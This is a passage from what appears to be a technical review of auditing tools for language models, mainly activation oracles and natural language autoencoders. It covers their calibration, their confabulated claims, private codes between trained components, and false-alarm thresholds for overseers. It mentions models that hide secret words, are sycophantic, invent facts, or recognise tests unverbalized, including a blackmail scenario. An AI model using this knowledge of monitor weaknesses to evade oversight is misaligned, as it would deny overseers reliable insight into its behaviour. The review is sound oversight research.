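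1. Run the target model on a prompt and record its activations at one layer, for example at the last ten tokens.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains one placeholder token for each recorded activation, followed by the question.
3. In an early layer of the oracle, add the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders.

The addition follows the formula

new activation = r + s × ‖r‖ × h / ‖h‖

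Here *r* is the oracle's own activation, *h* is the target model's, the bars denote length, and *s* is a strength, normally 1. If *r* is (3, 4), its length is 5, and adding an *h* of (0, 20) gives (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1), or (3, 9). The formula keeps only the direction of *h*, so an *h* of (0, 2) would give the same result, and the oracle never receives any information carried by the length of *h*.

The oracle's training uses about a million examples. Some ask about the instructions the target model received, and others ask yes-or-no questions about a text. The largest group asks for the words just before or after the recorded activations. None of these examples teach the oracle to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low. Its answers are fluent because the underlying language model can write a smooth sentence whatever the activations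 contain.

Training could teach an oracle to mark uncertain answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method for ordinary language models. The method sorts training questions by whether the model already answers them correctly, then trains the model to add "sure" to its answers to the questions it got right and "unsure" to the rest.

### Vague, invented and borrowed answers

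In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the released oracles on models solving math and logic problems and found that 49.4% of the oracles' answers were vague or generic. A typical one was "The model is uncertain about its calculations", which fits almost any math problem. An auditor would learn very little from even a well-calibrated confidence score for that answer.

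The oracle's more specific answers were often made up. While a model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle described the model as uncertain about "the exact number of fish in the pond". In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it. The oracle gave numbers such as 10 and 12 whether the right answer was −8,369 or 138.

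Some correct answers are also less informative than they look, because an auditor could get them by reading the transcript. So much of an oracle's training is about nearby words that it can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. To test for this, they gave a model either a complete problem or one with key information missing, and recorded activations over identical words in both cases. In 53 of 54 pairs, the oracle gave both versions the same verdict on whether information was missing. It also reported missing information in 59% of the complete problems.

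An oracle can answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle detected censorship at least as often without activations as with them, though there were only three questions per topic. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version of the study, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

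The oracle was better at identifying why a model was about to change course in its reasoning when it could choose from a list. It picked the right reason out of four 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few words. With 15 questions, that is a difference of about three answers. When the oracle had to explain the change in its own words, about 10% of its answers were both correct and specific.

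### Five measures of confidence

Torrielli and colleagues adapted five measures from research on ordinary language models:

- Token probability is the probability that the oracle gave to its answer word. If the word consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the confidence is 0.54. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large language models' probabilities are often well calibrated. However, one wording carries only part of an answer's probability when several wordings mean the same thing, so this measure may be too low.
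- Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. Wang and colleagues (2022) used it to choose among a model's answers to reasoning problems.
- Stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how sure it is. Ordinary chat models usually state too high a number.
- Label probability comes from asking the oracle to reply with one of five labels, from "very low" to "very high". The confidence is the probability of "very high", whichever label the oracle would have written.
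- Forced choice needs a list of possible answers. The auditor calculates the oracle's probability for each one and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The highest-scoring candidate is the answer, and its rescaled probability is the confidence.

Suppose an auditor measures agreement by asking twenty times for a model's secret word. Eleven answers are "moon", five are "secret", three are "cloud" and one is "night". The auditor records "moon" with a confidence of 11/20, or 0.55.

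The 0.55 is estimated from only twenty answers, so its standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 20), or about 0.11. Another twenty answers could easily give 0.45 or 0.65. Torrielli and colleagues found that ten samples gave most of the benefit of twenty.

### The secret-word test

In the secret-word task, a target model learns to give hints about a word without writing it. Torrielli and colleagues used 20 secret words and trained a separate target model for each. They combined each word with 100 prompts for the target model and three questions for the oracle, giving 6,000 samples per measure for each oracle. They tested four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters, two Qwen models and two Gemma models.

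The oracle receives the target model's activations but not its text. Without activations, its input would be the same for all 20 words, so its accuracy could be at most 5%. Accuracy was higher than 5% for every measure on every oracle.

The table gives the lowest and highest result across the four oracles. Agreement is for a sampling temperature of 1, the usual default.

| Measure | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
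|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 22–43% | 0.037–0.255 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Agreement | 22–43% | 0.057–0.177 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Stated confidence | 22–43% | 0.562–0.783 | 0.404–0.531 |
| Label probability | 22–43% | 0.069–0.425 | 0.635–0.813 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.078–0.131 | 0.922–0.959 |

Forced choice had the highest accuracy and AUROC on every oracle. At least 90% of the more confident half of its answers were correct. Stated confidence had the worst ECE and AUROC on every oracle.

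The best-calibrated measure depended on the oracle. Token probability had an ECE of 0.037 on Gemma-2-9B but 0.255 on Qwen3-8B. Even on Gemma-2-9B, its AUROC was only 0.666, so it separated correct answers from incorrect ones only modestly well. Agreement was the safest choice for free text because its worst ECE was lower than any other free-text measure's.

### Why a list of candidates helps

Depending on the oracle, 98% to 100% of wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle instead wrote something like "secret" or "password", often copying a word from the question. Forced choice gave the right word for 32% to 48% of these samples.

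In free text, generic words can take probability away from the right answer. Suppose the right answer is "moon", and the oracle gives it a probability of 0.12, "secret" 0.50, the other 19 candidates 0.03 in total, and unrelated words the rest. The most likely free-text answer is then "secret". Forced choice considers only the candidates, so the answer is "moon", with a confidence of 0.12/0.15, or 0.80.

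The same rescaling can give a wrong answer a high confidence score if the list is incomplete. If "moon" is missing and "cloud" has 0.024 of the remaining 0.03, forced choice returns "cloud", also with a confidence of 0.80. The right word was always on the list in the experiments, so the results don't cover this case.

A fixed set of answers can also help with yes-or-no questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) tested an oracle on sycophancy, in which a model tailors its answer to what the user seems to want. The oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, but its AUROC was 0.83. It tended to answer "No" to everything, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" was still informative. For example, if the oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 for sycophantic answers and 0.1 for others, it always writes "No", but the probabilities still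 rank every sycophantic answer above the others.

Bauer and colleagues think a habit of answering "No" largely explains why Jakkli and colleagues found near-chance performance on sycophancy. But Jakkli and colleagues also reported a best AUROC of about 0.60, which this habit would explain only if they calculated it from the written answers rather than the probabilities.

### Why stated confidence fails

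On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle wrote "100" as its confidence almost every time. On Qwen3.6-27B, stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. In one pair of samples from the Qwen3.6-27B oracle, where the secret word was "blue", stated confidence was 100% for both a right and a wrong answer, while agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

Torrielli and colleagues suggest that the oracle has inherited chat models' tendency to state high confidence whether or not they are right. The results for label probability support this, since "very high" was the most likely label on nearly every sample. But its exact probability was usually higher for right answers, so the oracle contains some information about correctness that the number it writes doesn't reflect.

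Ordinary language models also have such information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) used probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer was correct. The activations contained information about confidence that the token probabilities did not.

### Temperature and labeled examples

Agreement depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. If an oracle has two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first probability to 0.94, and raising the temperature to 2 lowers it to 0.67. Expected agreement rises and falls with this probability, but the most likely answer and its chance of being right stay the same.

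Raising the temperature can greatly improve calibration. On Gemma-2-9B, going from 0.3 to 1.5 cut ECE from 0.613 to 0.054, while accuracy stayed at about 22%. On Qwen3.6-27B, however, going from 1 to 2 reduced ECE from 0.147 to 0.077 but also reduced accuracy from 22.5% to 17.2% and AUROC from 0.851 to 0.770. The lower temperature is therefore better on that model for an auditor who mainly wants to rank answers.

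The best temperature ranged from 1 to 2 across the oracles, so Torrielli and colleagues use labeled words to choose it for each one, picking the temperature at which average agreement on those words is closest to the oracle's accuracy. With five labeled words, ECE on the remaining words was close to the best value found for each oracle. On Gemma-3-27B, it was 0.124, compared with 0.135 at the default temperature and 0.117 at the best one.

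Producing even five labeled words takes some work, because each requires training a target model to hide a known word. This took about two hours per model for the 27-billion-parameter versions. Each word also supplied 300 samples. All the words came from the same task, so they don't establish that a temperature tuned on secret words would suit other questions, such as those about a model's goals.

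With more labels, an analyst can rescale the confidence scores directly, as with Platt scaling for probes. Token probability then needs only one generation, compared with twenty for agreement, and its AUROC is close to agreement's. How well the rescaling works depends on where the labels come from. The table shows ECE on Qwen3-8B before and after Platt scaling.

| Measure | Same words: before | Same words: after | New words: before | New words: after |
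|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.258 | 0.018 | 0.172 | 0.128 |
| Agreement | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.094 |
| Stated confidence | 0.579 | 0.009 | 0.691 | 0.219 |

When the labeled samples covered the same words as the test, even stated confidence became almost perfectly calibrated, but only because the scaling had mainly learned the oracle's overall accuracy. On new words, the scaling helped much less and made agreement worse. On Qwen3.6-27B, however, the scaling worked well for new words too. An auditor looking for an unknown secret is in the situation shown in the last two columns, and can't tell in advance which oracle theirs will resemble.

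### Keeping only the answers that agree

An auditor can also use agreement as a filter. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for each secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least 80% of the samples agreed. Without the filter, the oracle's accuracy was 46.6%. The filter kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right.

Out of 1,000 items, the oracle would name the right word for 466. The filter would keep 194 answers, 183 right and 11 wrong. It would remove nearly all the mistakes but also withhold 283 right answers, so it is more useful to an auditor who needs a few trustworthy leads than to one who needs to find every problem.

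The 94.3% would probably be lower on harder questions. In this test, about 39% of right answers and about 2% of wrong ones passed the filter. If those rates held on a task where only 10% of answers are right, as with the explanations of why a model changes course, about 39 right answers and 19 wrong ones would pass out of every 1,000. Only about two-thirds of the kept answers would then be right. The pass rates might also change, since an oracle may repeat its mistakes more consistently on some tasks than on others.

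Bauer and colleagues also changed the training by replacing the original questions with ones that are hard to answer from the nearby text alone, supplying activations from several layers, and making the added activations stronger. The new oracles gave vague answers and invented details less often, but both problems remained common. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a newer recipe that supplies activations from every layer. Torrielli and colleagues tested only oracles trained with the original recipe, so their ranking of the five measures may not hold for oracles trained with the later ones.

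### When nobody can list the answers

An auditor looking for a hidden goal usually has no list of candidates and no labeled examples. In this case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement at a temperature of 1 to decide which answers to check by hand first, since the order matters more than the exact probability. Token probability also ranks answers better than chance on every oracle and needs only one generation.

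Low agreement is not evidence that a model has no hidden information. In 44% to 64% of samples, depending on the oracle, none of the twenty answers named the secret word. Forced choice still identified the word in about a quarter of those samples, so the oracle had some information that did not appear in its answers.

The secret-word test is also easier than a real audit, even for measures that don't need a list. Torrielli and colleagues used the 20 words to extract an answer from each piece of free text, but an auditor would need another way to decide whether two sentences give the same answer. They also used task accuracy to choose the layer for three of the four oracles. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% at one layer and 6% at another, so an auditor without labels could easily pick the wrong layer.

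Every target model in the test had a secret, so the results don't show how often an oracle would confidently report a secret in a model without one. An oracle reported missing information in 59% of complete problems, which suggests that false alarms could be common.

High agreement can also come from a blind spot in the oracle. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that already had a secret word. In one setting, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, but one trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time. A probe could still detect the word inside the second kind of oracle. These oracles were often confident in a different word, so an auditor could not have relied on a confidence score to catch the error.

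Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same effect with a model trained to prefer Italian food. They tentatively suggest that an oracle learns to ignore any information present in all its training activations, because such information never helps answer a training question. An auditor can avoid the problem by training the oracle on an earlier version of the model that lacks the behavior. But if the behavior emerged gradually or during the model's initial training, there may be no such version.

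Fixed answer options don't guarantee a good result either. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write the symbol § in its response when it recognizes a test, but not to mention the test in its reasoning. They then compared the probabilities an oracle gave to "evaluation" and "deployment" before the symbol appeared. The best of 18 versions of this measure had a median AUROC of 0.632 across four benchmarks. The best version for the underlying language model, which had no oracle training, reached 0.580.

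This question is close to the one in the blackmail case, where a natural language autoencoder described a suspicion that the scenario was a test. The two answers were known in advance, and Donnelly and colleagues needed labels to find the best version, so an auditor without labels might do worse. The symbol is an imperfect label because the model wrote it mostly for exam-style questions and rarely for harmful requests that its base model had sometimes recognized as tests.

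A more realistic test would hide the answer from the person reading the oracle's output. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) does this with a language model, which must identify an unknown behavior from an oracle's descriptions. Researchers could measure how often a confident description is a false alarm by recording a confidence score for each description and including models with no hidden behavior.

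## Checking single claims in descriptions of activations

An activation oracle needs a question, and the question can lead it to invent an answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. Its descriptions usually mix true claims with false ones, so an auditor needs a reliability estimate for each claim as well as for the whole description.

### Training an NLA

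The model that writes the description is the verbalizer, and the one that rebuilds the activation from it is the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them in two stages:

1. Another language model reads snippets of text and guesses what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.
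2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and earns more reward for those that let the reconstructor rebuild it more accurately. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it learned in the first stage.

The second stage minimizes the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖activation − reconstruction‖²

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation:

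FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖activation − average activation‖²)

If the loss is 0.15 and guessing the average would give a loss of 0.50, the FVE is 0.70. The first stage usually reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

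### The score attached to each description

FVE is an average, but an auditor can also calculate the reconstruction error for a single description, which requires no labels. In the example above, a description with an error of 0.05 would score 0.90 by the same formula. Each description therefore seems to have its own quality score.

The score does reflect the content of the descriptions. Dingeto tested a released NLA for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, using a version of the score in which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The descriptions averaged 0.84, while the original text, given to the reconstructor in their place, scored only 0.27. Paraphrasing the descriptions preserved 89% of the score, but masking their content words preserved only 4%, so the reconstructor was responding to what the words mean, not to a code hidden in the exact wording.

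Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can identify an activation without describing it truthfully. A taxi driver who knows that a passenger always confuses two street names can reach the right address from the wrong name. The reconstructor could similarly recover the right activation from a false description, because it trains alongside the verbalizer and can learn its consistent errors.

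### Which claims tend to be true

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, including a passage about Korean historical records. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the descriptions into claims and judged whether the text supported each one. Three signals helped to separate true claims from false ones:

- Themes were more reliable than details. The text supported about 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of those naming a person or other entity, and 24% of those giving a detail such as a quotation.
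- Repeated claims were more reliable. The researchers described the last ten tokens of each text separately, and claims about the final token that also appeared at earlier tokens were more often true.
- Deleting a true claim raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones.

The deletion results were noisy on individual texts, and the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims. Most false claims were related to the text's subject. One NLA claim was that the Korean passage referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle it does not mention.

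All these results concern claims about the input text. Nobody has measured how well the signals work for claims about the model's thinking, which are the claims an auditor most needs them for.

### One description, claim by claim

Suppose a description of the Korean passage makes the three claims below. These claims resemble ones from the study, but the numbers in the table are invented.

| Claim | Kind | Earlier descriptions that repeat it (of 9) | Rise in error when deleted |
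|---|---|---|---|
| The text is about records of the Joseon dynasty | Theme | 7 | 0.020 |
| The text mentions a man named Jungjong | Entity | 3 | 0.004 |
| The text refers to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* | Detail | 0 | 0.006 |

All three signals favor the first claim. The third claim is a detail that no other description repeats, so it is probably false. Deleting it raises the error slightly more than deleting the second claim does, but a difference this small could easily be noise.

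With enough labeled claims, an auditor could turn these signals into probabilities. Suppose 40% of true claims and 10% of false ones appear in at least three earlier descriptions. Passing that test multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four, and failing it multiplies them by two-thirds. If the first two claims pass and the third fails, their probabilities go from the measured rates of 64%, 28% and 24% to 88%, 61% and 17%.

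The recurrence rates in this calculation are invented, and real ones probably differ between themes and details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the signals informally. They read descriptions for themes and give more weight to a specific claim when it recurs.

### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto tested the reconstruction score more directly by replacing a single claim with a false alternative and measuring how far the score fell. The reconstruction counted as depending on the claim if the score fell by more than 0.05, which happened for only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims from the Qwen NLA. Other thresholds gave 1.6% to 4.2%. A description can therefore score 0.84 even though changing almost any one of its details would barely lower the score.

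The 2% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a related control, the score detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed claims at the same rate, the real share would be about 7.5%, which is still small.

The problem may be partly that the activation doesn't contain the details. Probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the text's overall meaning, but the verbalizer still generated specific claims.

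A claim can be false even when the score depends on it. Dingeto trained small models on synthetic stories in which every fact is known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description scored 0.94 but placed her at a market with a mirror.

| Word in the description | True? | Fall in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |
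| paint | No | 0.14 |
| shell | No | 0.00 |

Here the signal is misleading, because three of the false words matter more to the reconstruction than the true one. Training had produced a private code between the verbalizer and reconstructor, in which a false word carried useful information. Such codes appeared in all five standard training runs.

A reconstructor that has never trained with the verbalizer can expose these codes. When Dingeto swapped one in, the share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Most true claims that had affected the score still did. An auditor can therefore distrust a claim that affects the score only with the reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer, but the swap can't show that the remaining claims are true.

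### Better reconstruction with more unsupported claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained NLAs for three open models and found that false claims increased with FVE, which suggests that they are not just a sign of unfinished training. An index combining the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects had a correlation with FVE of between 0.78 and 0.96 over training, depending on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs, so the increase may not be universal.

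For four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of claims. These figures differ somewhat from the share of false claims, because an unsupported claim can be true. For example, if a model is planning to end a line with "rabbit", a description of that plan is true, but the measure counts it as unsupported because the word has not appeared yet.

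The descriptions were still useful as a whole. A language model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. But a description could convey what kind of text came next and still get the details wrong. One source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the sentence was revealing someone's real name, but offered three wrong names.

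*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment that gives stronger evidence for the same point. Researchers started training one natural language autoencoder (NLA) on deliberately implausible descriptions. After training, 99.3% of its claims were still implausible, yet its fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA. About 92% of the normal NLA's claims were also implausible. The two FVEs were too close to show which NLA had started from implausible descriptions.

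### Why the reward does not favor the true account

Denamganaï traces the problem to the training objective, which compares each reconstruction with one activation and doesn't require the description to rule out a false account. Suppose a verbalizer swaps the words "reward" and "penalty" in everything it writes, and its reconstructor swaps them back before reading. The reconstructions and scores stay the same, but a person reading the text would draw the opposite conclusion, so even a perfect score can't guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

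This proves only what is possible. The first stage of training and the style penalty both push the verbalizer toward ordinary English, and scores might still rise with accuracy in practice.

Denamganaï therefore tested the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B on about 95 conversations each. A language model wrote short true accounts of each conversation, then made up to eight false rivals for each by changing one or two claims. For example, a rival might say "copyright" where the true account said "trademark". Another language model read the NLA's description and tried to pick out the true account. The result is a gain over a baseline, or floor, in which the judge reads a description from a different conversation:

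gain = (AUROC − floor) / (1 − floor)

For Qwen, the AUROC was 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was 26%. When the same judge read the conversation itself, the gain was nearly 100%. The descriptions worked much better when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, with an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen. They were therefore useful for identifying the conversation but much less useful for telling which of two similar accounts was true.

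Gemma's reconstructor worked as well as Qwen's own for judging Qwen's descriptions, so private codes were not the main cause. Gemma's reconstructor did have an advantage on Gemma's descriptions, but only when the true account kept its original wording.

### Claims about the model's own processing

We can rarely tell from a conversation what the model was thinking. Denamganaï built a test where a second run of the model settles this. Each prompt hinted at one answer to a multiple-choice question, and the model gave that answer. Running the question again without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but judges who read the NLA's descriptions gained at most 8%.

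Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B. Their changes to NLA training improved most results but not this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe is some evidence against this, though the two tests used different models and prompts.

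NLAs did better on other hidden information. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess an essay writer's native language, the period of a book and the age of a blogger. The model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, for almost every wording of the question. In another test, a broken tool led the model to invent a fact without admitting it, and some descriptions indicated that the fact was fake. Only about 1% of descriptions did so when the model had invented nothing. This low false-alarm rate makes a positive finding more believable, although results on this test varied widely between training runs.

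Another way to check a claim is to edit it and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an NLA describe an activation from the middle of a rhyming couplet, and the description mentioned "rabbit". They changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The model then ended the couplet with a mouse rhyme about half the time.

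Šekrst and Geld accept that results like this show that an internal state affects the output, but they argue that the results don't show that the description names the state correctly. They make the same objection to the directional check on suspicion of testing, since a state that represents only "this prompt looks artificial" would rise and fall in the same way as one that represents "this is a test". In the blackmail case, the sentence about a constructed scenario could reflect either state. The two have different implications, because a model can represent a prompt as artificial without representing its actions as having no real consequences.

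### Probes as a second reader

A probe doesn't take the description as input, so the verbalizer's wording can't influence it. Dingeto used probes to check claims about the synthetic stories, flagging a claim when the probe confidently read a value from the activation that differed from the claimed one. All 27 flagged claims were false, but there were 733 false claims about facts that the activation could have held. Most of those facts were encoded too weakly for the probe to read.

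RECAP addresses this by changing how the model itself is trained. The developer attaches small linear classifiers that must predict chosen facts from the activation, and trains everything together on

total loss = language-modeling loss + *w* × classifier loss

where *w* sets how much the classifiers matter. The model learns to keep the chosen facts readable. An auditor then fits new probes, since the original classifiers could have picked up habits of their own.

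Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a small language model, with claims about whether certain words had appeared in the recent text. The new probes ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for probes on a model trained without RECAP. The new probes caught 93% of false claims, and 87% of the claims they flagged were false.

Dingeto also tested the probes on tampered descriptions, replacing true words with whichever false ones best preserved the reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the fall in score that a random false word would cause, so the score was almost useless for detecting the changes. The probes still had an AUROC of 0.95 with RECAP, compared with 0.51 without it.

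The protection covers only what the developer chose in advance, and probes for words outside that list worked no better on the RECAP model than on the ordinary one. The benefit also faded within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers. This differs from probe drift because even new probes could no longer read the facts. Auditors face a larger obstacle because RECAP needs correct labels. These are easy to get for words in a text, but nobody has them for whether a model believes it is being tested.

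### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues instead change the verbalizer's reward. They point out that the standard reward can fail to reward true and informative statements. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero. A reconstructor that must make one guess therefore does no better than it would without the description, and the verbalizer gets no reward.

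Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between up and right, the word "horizontal" is enough for the reconstructor to infer that the original points right. The table shows the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support.

| Model | Standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
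|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions were about as useful as before for identifying properties of the text, with accuracy changing by less than one percentage point. But most claims were still unsupported, and the new reward doesn't depend on whether claims are true either. An auditor who picked a random claim from a Flow-NLA description would still have little reason to believe it.

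In the last 50 rounds of training, Bazzani and Mossing used a language model to check each description against the text and several possible continuations, rewarding accurate claims and penalizing false ones. This substantially increased the share of accurate claims about the text. The main drawback was that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations.

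Using this reward throughout training worked less well, because the NLA learned to avoid mistakes by being vague. For example, when a text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The supervised NLA wrote "likely university setting", which is accurate but would rarely help an auditor.

The language model that checks the claims neither rewards nor penalizes statements about the inner state of the model under study, since it can't verify them. The training may therefore make the checkable claims more accurate without improving the ones an auditor most needs. It could also remove a useful warning, because many false claims about the text from an ordinary NLA are a reason to doubt its claims about the model's thinking. After this training, accurate claims about the text are weaker evidence that the rest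 of the description is accurate.

Choosing among finished descriptions reduces false claims only a little. When Dingeto had a language model pick the most truthful of five descriptions of each activation, the share of false claims fell from 74.7% to 68.8%.

### How much repetition adds

Ten descriptions that repeat a claim do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence for it. Each position in a text draws on earlier ones, so neighboring activations share much of their content. In Dingeto, a control that should have scored at chance scored well above it because it paired activations from neighboring positions in the same document. The descriptions also come from the same verbalizer. If it tends to describe any formal prompt as a test, it will probably do so at many positions.

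*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) fine-tuned four models to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", then described their activations with natural language autoencoders trained on the original models. On text that was identical for all three words, the descriptions named the correct word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The difference must therefore come from the activations.

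By these figures, a mention is at least four times as likely when the word is correct as when it is wrong. Suppose an auditor gives a word a 10% chance of being the secret and then finds it in three descriptions. If the mentions are independent, together they multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to 88%. If the second and third only repeat the first, the three together multiply the odds by four and raise the probability to 31%. The correct probability is presumably between these two, and closer to 31% when the descriptions come from adjacent positions.

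A comparison can rule out some of the verbalizer's habits as explanations for a claim. When Claude Opus 4.6 unexpectedly answered an English prompt in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A general tendency to mention foreign languages would not produce this pattern. They later found faulty training examples that explained the model's behavior.

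A claim that doesn't recur can still be true. In the secret-word study, the correct word was missing from at least 73% of positions. Bazzani and Mossing found that their NLA named secret words far more often at the start of a response than elsewhere, whereas signs of an invented fact were about equally common throughout the passage containing it. On the blackmail test, even descriptions of tokens next to a written suspicion of being tested did not mention that suspicion. An auditor should therefore give more weight to a claim's absence from the descriptions when the model is likely to represent the information at many positions.

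Several descriptions of the same activation can share an error, as can repeated answers from one oracle. A second NLA with different training would be a better check, though it could share the first one's biases if both learned from the same initial summaries. A probe or an intervention on the model is less likely to repeat the verbalizer's mistakes.

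## What an overseer needs before acting on one explanation

An overseer who reads in an explanation that a model suspected it was being tested could ignore the explanation, study the transcript more closely or delay the model's release. The explanation has to be more reliable to justify a delay than to justify closer reading, because an unnecessary delay is much worse than an unnecessary hour of reading.

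### From costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that there is a real problem. *F* is the cost of a false alarm (acting when there is no problem), and *M* is the cost of a miss (failing to act when there is one). On average, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *F* and not acting costs *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore better when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

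Suppose a closer look at a transcript takes one hour, and finding a real problem saves 20 hours of later work. A false alarm wastes 1 hour, while a miss loses 19, the 20 hours that would have been saved minus the hour of reading. The threshold for taking a closer look is therefore a 1/20, or 5%, probability of a real problem. If a closer look catches only half of real problems, a miss loses 0.5 × 20 − 1 = 9 hours on average, and the threshold rises to 10%.

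If halting a release unnecessarily does three times as much harm as missing a real problem, a halt is justified only when the explanation is at least 75% likely to be correct. An explanation could fall far below that threshold and still justify an hour of reading.

To use this rule, an overseer needs *p*, the probability of a real problem. Most reliability estimates, such as standard errors and stability scores, don't give that probability. A badly calibrated confidence score doesn't either, but it may still help the overseer choose which transcripts to read first.

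The probability of a problem also differs from the probability that the explanation is right. Suppose an explanation that reports a problem has a 60% chance of being right, and a problem exists in 10% of the cases where it is wrong. Then *p* is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 64%.

### Rare problems

Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain a real problem, and a method flags 90% of those and 4% of the rest. It flags 9 real problems and about 400 harmless transcripts, so 2.2% of its flags are right. That is below the 5% needed to justify even an hour of reading per flag. To reach the 75% threshold for halting a release, the method could flag no more than 3 of the 9,990 harmless transcripts.

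A false-alarm rate of 4% is realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts for suspicion of a test, though with so few transcripts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. That would mean about 50 to 1,400 false alarms in 10,000 such transcripts.

If half the transcripts in a test set contain a real problem, 96% of this method's flags on that set are right. A confidence score calibrated on that set would be far too high in ordinary use, where real problems are much rarer, even if the method worked just as well.

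A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Running such a method, with the same error rates, on the flagged transcripts would leave about 8 real problems and 16 false alarms, so 34% of the remaining flags would be right. If the second method instead repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 200 false alarms would remain, and only 4% of the flags would be right.

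### Many looks at one transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if any one of the descriptions did. A rule like this multiplies the chances for error. If each look has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%

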